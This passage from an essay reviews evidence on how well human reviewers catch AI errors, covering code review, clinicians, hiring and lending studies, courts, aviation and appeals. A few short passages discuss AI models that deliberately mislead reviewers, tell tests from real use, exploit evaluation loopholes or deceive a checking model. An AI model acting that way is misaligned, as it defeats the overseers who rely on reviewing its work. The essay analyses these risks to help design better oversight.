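Human code review has not declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. The share of pull requests with a formal human review stayed at about 80% for those without traces of AI authorship and was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for most of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

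Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked developers at a large software company how code review had changed. Of the 322 who answered, 71% said they now concentrated more on high-level matters such as design and intent. This could be a sensible division of labour, with AI handling routine defects and people deciding whether the change is a good idea. But interviewees also described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, and developers who used AI to help with review reported no less difficulty keeping up.

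Half of the 322 also said code review had become less valuable for learning new approaches to coding, while 28% disagreed. Reading colleagues' code is one way engineers learn to tell good solutions from bad ones. If they learn less from it, companies may eventually have fewer people who can review AI-written code well.

Newman and colleagues recommend that programmers work through an AI review of their code before asking a colleague to look at it. For companies, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the depth of review, deciding in advance which changes don't need human approval, and tracking the code that people no longer read. A company could also insert known bugs into a test copy of its software and count how many its reviewers catch, which would be easier and safer than planting errors in a hospital's AI output.

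## How far the clinical evidence carries over

Most people who review AI output are not clinicians. They screen job applicants, decide on loans and benefits, or approve code. The argument for applying the clinical evidence to them has four premises and a conclusion:

- A rule or safety plan counts on reviewers to catch an AI's errors.
- Clinicians are among the people best placed to catch such errors.
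- Clinicians catch fewer of the errors when they can see the AI's wrong answer than when they judge alone.
- Other reviewers work under conditions that are no better.
- Therefore, nobody should assume that human review reliably catches an AI's errors unless a test of that particular arrangement shows that it does.

The conclusion is about who has to produce evidence. It allows that some reviewers may do well, and it doesn't predict what share of an AI's errors any group will catch. Mammogram readers using AI found 39% of the cancers the AI had missed, but a bank can't use that figure to estimate how many of an AI's wrong loan refusals its officers will correct.

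### Testing the premises

Regulation relies heavily on human review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard that every regime relies on, including the GDPR, the AI Act and the Indian judgment on Aadhaar, a national biometric identity system. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) describes a growing view that automated decisions need human involvement to guard against misclassification and bias. Employers rely on human review too. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies rejected job applications without human review.

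Few rules rely on human review alone. The EU AI Act also requires risk management, logging and monitoring, so someone may still find an error that the reviewer missed. Automation bias matters most where the reviewer is the last check, such as when a hospital builds its own risk score and no regulator examines it.

Clinicians' training and access to other evidence make them better placed than many reviewers to catch an AI's errors, but pilots and engineers have advantages that clinicians lack. US aviation regulators expect pilots to keep up their manual flying skills and continually check that automated outputs are reasonable, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*. An engineer can run a piece of code many times before approving it. So if clinicians miss an AI's errors, recruiters probably will too, but engineers with thorough tests may not.

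The claim that wrong AI answers make clinicians miss more errors holds only for some errors. When mammogram readers used AI, they missed more of the cancers it had not marked, but its false marks did not mislead them. Several other experiments did not test clinicians without AI for comparison, and the large screening trial did not measure how often clinicians caught errors, so these studies can't confirm or contradict the claim.

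Reviewers outside medicine may work in conditions no better than clinicians', depending on the job. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. All three conditions can easily occur in benefits offices and banks. Feedback may be scarce there too. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues interviewed 13 hiring and banking professionals, who complained that they did not learn how their decisions or the AI's turned out. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI.

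| | Clinicians | Reviewers of hiring or credit systems | People checking frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise relative to the AI | Often enough to judge the case alone | They know the field, but may predict outcomes less well than the AI | Often below the AI on the task |
| Feedback on outcomes | Biopsies and follow-up settle many cases, sometimes years later | They may see how accepted applicants turn out, but not what rejected ones would have done | Fast when code fails at once, absent when nobody has an independent answer |
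| Time per case | About 36 seconds per inbox message, or 72 per screening mammogram | Varies by employer; four minutes for five résumés in one experiment | About 20 minutes per question in one experiment; code reviewers are struggling to keep up |
| Cost of checking | Low for a marked spot, high for an image without marks | Low for a fact on a form, high for discrimination that shows only across many decisions | Low with good tests or formal proofs, otherwise possibly higher than redoing the work |
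| Shared blind spots | People and algorithms struggle with many of the same images | Reviewers may hold the prejudices that the AI learned from past decisions | Training on human ratings can preserve errors that raters do not notice |
| Whether the system might mislead on purpose | Not a realistic concern with current image-reading tools | Unlikely, though applicants may try to game the system | Possible, and difficult to test for |

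Recruiters and loan officers clearly get worse feedback than clinicians. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so its staff can't learn from wrong refusals. Both groups may have more time than clinicians, because a lender could spend an hour on a difficult application. People checking frontier AI are worse off than clinicians in most respects, unless a machine can verify the work.

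The possibility of deliberate deception makes the clinical evidence less useful for frontier AI. A thyroid tool's mistakes do not depend on who is checking. A model that meant to mislead its reviewer could put its errors where she was least likely to look, so a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes would overstate how many of those errors she would catch. Errors planted to test reviewers might not reveal the problem either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now distinguish between tests and real use more often. This does not show that they intend to deceive anyone, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

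### Hiring and lending

In two large experiments, people failed to remove an AI's discrimination from hiring or lending decisions, but the results differ on how closely people followed the AI.

Wilson and colleagues gave 528 people job descriptions, each with five résumés, and four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. The résumés had work histories of similar quality and signalled race through names and memberships. Without AI, or with a simulated AI that showed no racial bias, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time. Under some conditions, the bias affected even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

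This was a hard test of human review because the candidates were about equally qualified. A participant could defend almost any single choice, so the discrimination showed only in the pattern of choices. People might do better at rejecting an obviously unqualified candidate. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers connect their result with similar findings in medical diagnosis and argue that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough.

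Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some chose alone, while others saw grades from a "generic" AI, which favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants with an AI which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had done well on an addition task or had repaid more money in a lending game.

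The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

Even this weak influence changed whom participants chose. Those without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. An influence that changes five choices in 100 is too small for a reviewer to notice in her own work, but over 10,000 decisions it would change 500.

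Gaudeul and colleagues describe their result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They also report that participants followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. This is weaker evidence of selective deference than it appears, because someone who ignored the AI would also agree with it more often when it shared her preferences. In a more direct test, participants' own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI.

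People may have followed the AI much more closely in Wilson and colleagues' experiment because they had less other information. They had little reason to prefer one candidate to another, whereas the professionals could compare education, income and interview scores. EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, concludes from the study of professionals that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Both experiments support that conclusion, despite the difference in how closely people followed the AI.

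### Courts and public agencies

Some US judges see a risk score before deciding what to do with a person who has just been arrested. One such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scores the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and separately flags the risk of violence. As *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains, a fixed formula combines these scores with other information, such as local tolerance for risk. It then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no payment up front, but the judge can decide otherwise.

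*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed preliminary data from the first randomised trial of this tool. It found tentative signs that the tool helped avoid needlessly harsh decisions for women, regardless of their risk, and encouraged stricter decisions for men with high risk scores. The tool appeared to widen the gender gap and had little effect on racial differences. A later review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers know little about how judges respond to them.

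Judges therefore do not generally seem to defer to risk scores, unlike the many clinicians who followed wrong advice. But deferring less does not make them good reviewers, as with the dermatologists who relied little on AI. Judges' mistaken overrides are also hard to count, because a defendant who stays in jail has no chance to miss a court date.

Experiments on public administration found clearer signs of selective deference. Participants judged teachers using a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's, and there was no evidence of automation bias. But they tended to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether an algorithm or a person had made the prediction. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite research in which public officials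 trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement.

An average catch rate can hide selective deference. Suppose an AI makes equal numbers of mistakes against two groups of benefit claimants, and a caseworker corrects 80% of those against one group and 20% of those against the other. Her overall catch rate is 50%, and the agency would have to measure the rate for each group separately to detect the disparity.

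Human reviewers in public agencies can catch an algorithm's mistakes. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, cites child-welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. But in its writers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Experience with a tool may therefore not be enough to teach a caseworker when to override it.

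### Aviation

Autopilots have made flying safer, partly because pilots no longer have to pay continuous attention on long flights. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* adds that automation can make people cross-check information less often.

*Flight rules for clinical AI* describes a senior pilot who called some younger colleagues "children of the magenta line", after the computer-generated course on their displays. They depended on the autopilot and lacked the skill and confidence to fly by hand. Reforms began in the late 1970s but did not become established practice until the late 1990s. The problem persisted even then. In 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed at San Francisco after its crew failed to notice in time that the plane was flying too slowly.

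Aviation supports the clinical findings because the pilots were trained professionals whose own lives were at risk. It also suggests that institutions can reduce the problem, since airlines use simulators to train pilots for failures and investigators publish the causes of crashes. Few recruiters or loan officers have comparable training or investigations.

### Users and appointed overseers

One objection to applying the clinical evidence elsewhere is that a clinician uses the AI to do her own job, while an appointed overseer only monitors it. A bank's compliance officer, for example, has no customer waiting and no loan decision of her own to defend. She may find it easier to question the AI, in which case the clinical experiments would underestimate how well she oversees it.

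Many reviewers also use the AI they oversee. Gaube and colleagues treat user and overseer as roles that one person can hold, as a radiologist does when she corrects one report and also tells the hospital about a pattern of errors. A recruiter who chooses candidates from an AI's shortlist has both roles too, so the clinical evidence applies to her fairly directly.

Standing apart also has drawbacks, because people find it hard to stay vigilant when they only monitor. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that investigators have linked inadequate monitoring to several major aviation incidents. Appointing more overseers may not help if each expects another to act. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this kind when they worked through a hiring example with two designated overseers.

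How far the clinical results apply depends on what the overseer does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a person in the loop from one on the loop, who monitors the system and handles exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The clinical results show how often people in the loop catch errors. They are weaker evidence about people on the loop and almost no evidence about people over the loop, who look for patterns rather than single errors.

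Each of these arrangements depends on the system giving a person an output to consider. An AI agent may take many actions before it reports back, and a person who sees only the final report can't correct the steps along the way. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several AI agents interact.

### Work that a machine can check

The clinical evidence carries over poorly to outputs that are easier to check than to produce. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a formal proof, so fatigue and trust in the author don't affect the result. Tests can similarly check code, but only in the situations that someone thought to include. Easy checks should also reduce automation bias, which Romeo and Conti link to the difficulty of verification.

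But in these cases, most of the protection comes from the automatic check. Suppose 100 changes to a program contain defects, the tests catch 90, and an engineer catches three of the other ten. Together they catch 93%, but the engineer catches only 30% of the defects the tests miss. If the company wrote worse tests and expected her to make up for them, many more defects would get through.

The engineer also has to judge what the tests don't measure, such as whether they describe what customers need. A mathematician has to check that the software verified the theorem she wanted. An AI can sometimes pass a test without doing the intended task, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. Easily checked work is therefore an exception to the argument, but only for the properties that the check covers.

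### Evidence beyond images

Much of the clinical evidence comes from radiology, where readers search for small, rare abnormalities and errors of omission may be unusually common. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. A loan officer reading a one-page application isn't looking for a faint shadow, so there is little reason to expect her detection to fall by almost half, as the mammogram readers' did.

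Errors of commission occur in many other tasks. Physicians sent AI-drafted messages that contained mistakes and accepted wrong written diagnoses. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which wrong alerts increased prescribing errors. It also cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. This led to unnecessary drug treatment in 10% of cases.

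The clinicians rejected about three-quarters of the wrong electrocardiogram diagnoses, a higher share than in most of the experiments described earlier, possibly because they found the tracings easy to check. If so, how easy an error is to check predicts a reviewer's performance better than whether the error appears in an image.

### AI help for the reviewer

A second AI could point the reviewer to likely errors. Suppose the first AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and the second flags 60% of those errors and 10% of the correct answers. The reviewer receives 110 flagged cases, of which 12 are errors. If she examines only the flagged cases, she can spend about nine times as long on each as she could if she examined all 1,000.

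This could make her much better at judging the flagged cases, but she can't catch more than 60% of the errors. The other eight errors are among the 890 cases that the checking model passed, so she now relies on the absence of a flag, just as the mammogram readers relied on the absence of a mark. Reviewing some randomly chosen cases along with the flagged ones would partly protect against this, because it would give her a chance to find errors the checking model misses.

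The checking model may make the same mistakes as the model it checks, as with the traffic-light scores for medical advice. A model that misled people on purpose might also mislead its checker, especially if the checker was a copy of it. AI help can make human review more effective, but a company would have to test the human reviewer and the checking model together on the errors that matter.

### Accountability and appeals

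Human review also has purposes that do not depend on catching most of the AI's errors. A person refused a loan may want someone to hear her explanation, and she needs someone to answer for the decision. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines human-in-the-loop arrangements in consumer lending. HIIG, the researchers' institute, argues in a summary of this research that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. For example, a borrower might explain that her income fell because of an illness that has since ended. The loan officer can then use information the AI never had, even if he would not have noticed a mistake in its calculation.

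Accountability also requires more than a signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, under which a system's behaviour must lead back to a person who understood and could influence it. A caseworker who approves hundreds of decisions without understanding the system does not meet this condition. Holding her responsible would shift blame to front-line staff, as Green found many oversight policies do.

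The right to contest a decision can also make review more accurate, because people who received a wrong decision have more reason to complain. Suppose an AI refuses 1,000 loans and 50 of the refusals are wrong. If 40% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and 10% of the others do, an officer receives 115 appeals, of which 20 are justified. The table shows what happens if the officer performs at the same rates as the hypothetical endocrinologist, catching 50% of errors and wrongly overriding 5% of correct answers.

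| Refusals reviewed | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 25 | About 48 |
| The 115 appeals | 10 | About 5 |

The same officer increases the number of errors when he reviews everything but reduces it when he reviews only appeals. He might reduce it further because applicants can show him where the AI went wrong. But he may do little to advocate for them. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

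Appeals also help only people who suspect an error. In this example, 30 of the 50 wrongly refused applicants never appeal. A woman whose cancer both the AI and the radiologist missed has no reason to contest the result until she develops symptoms.
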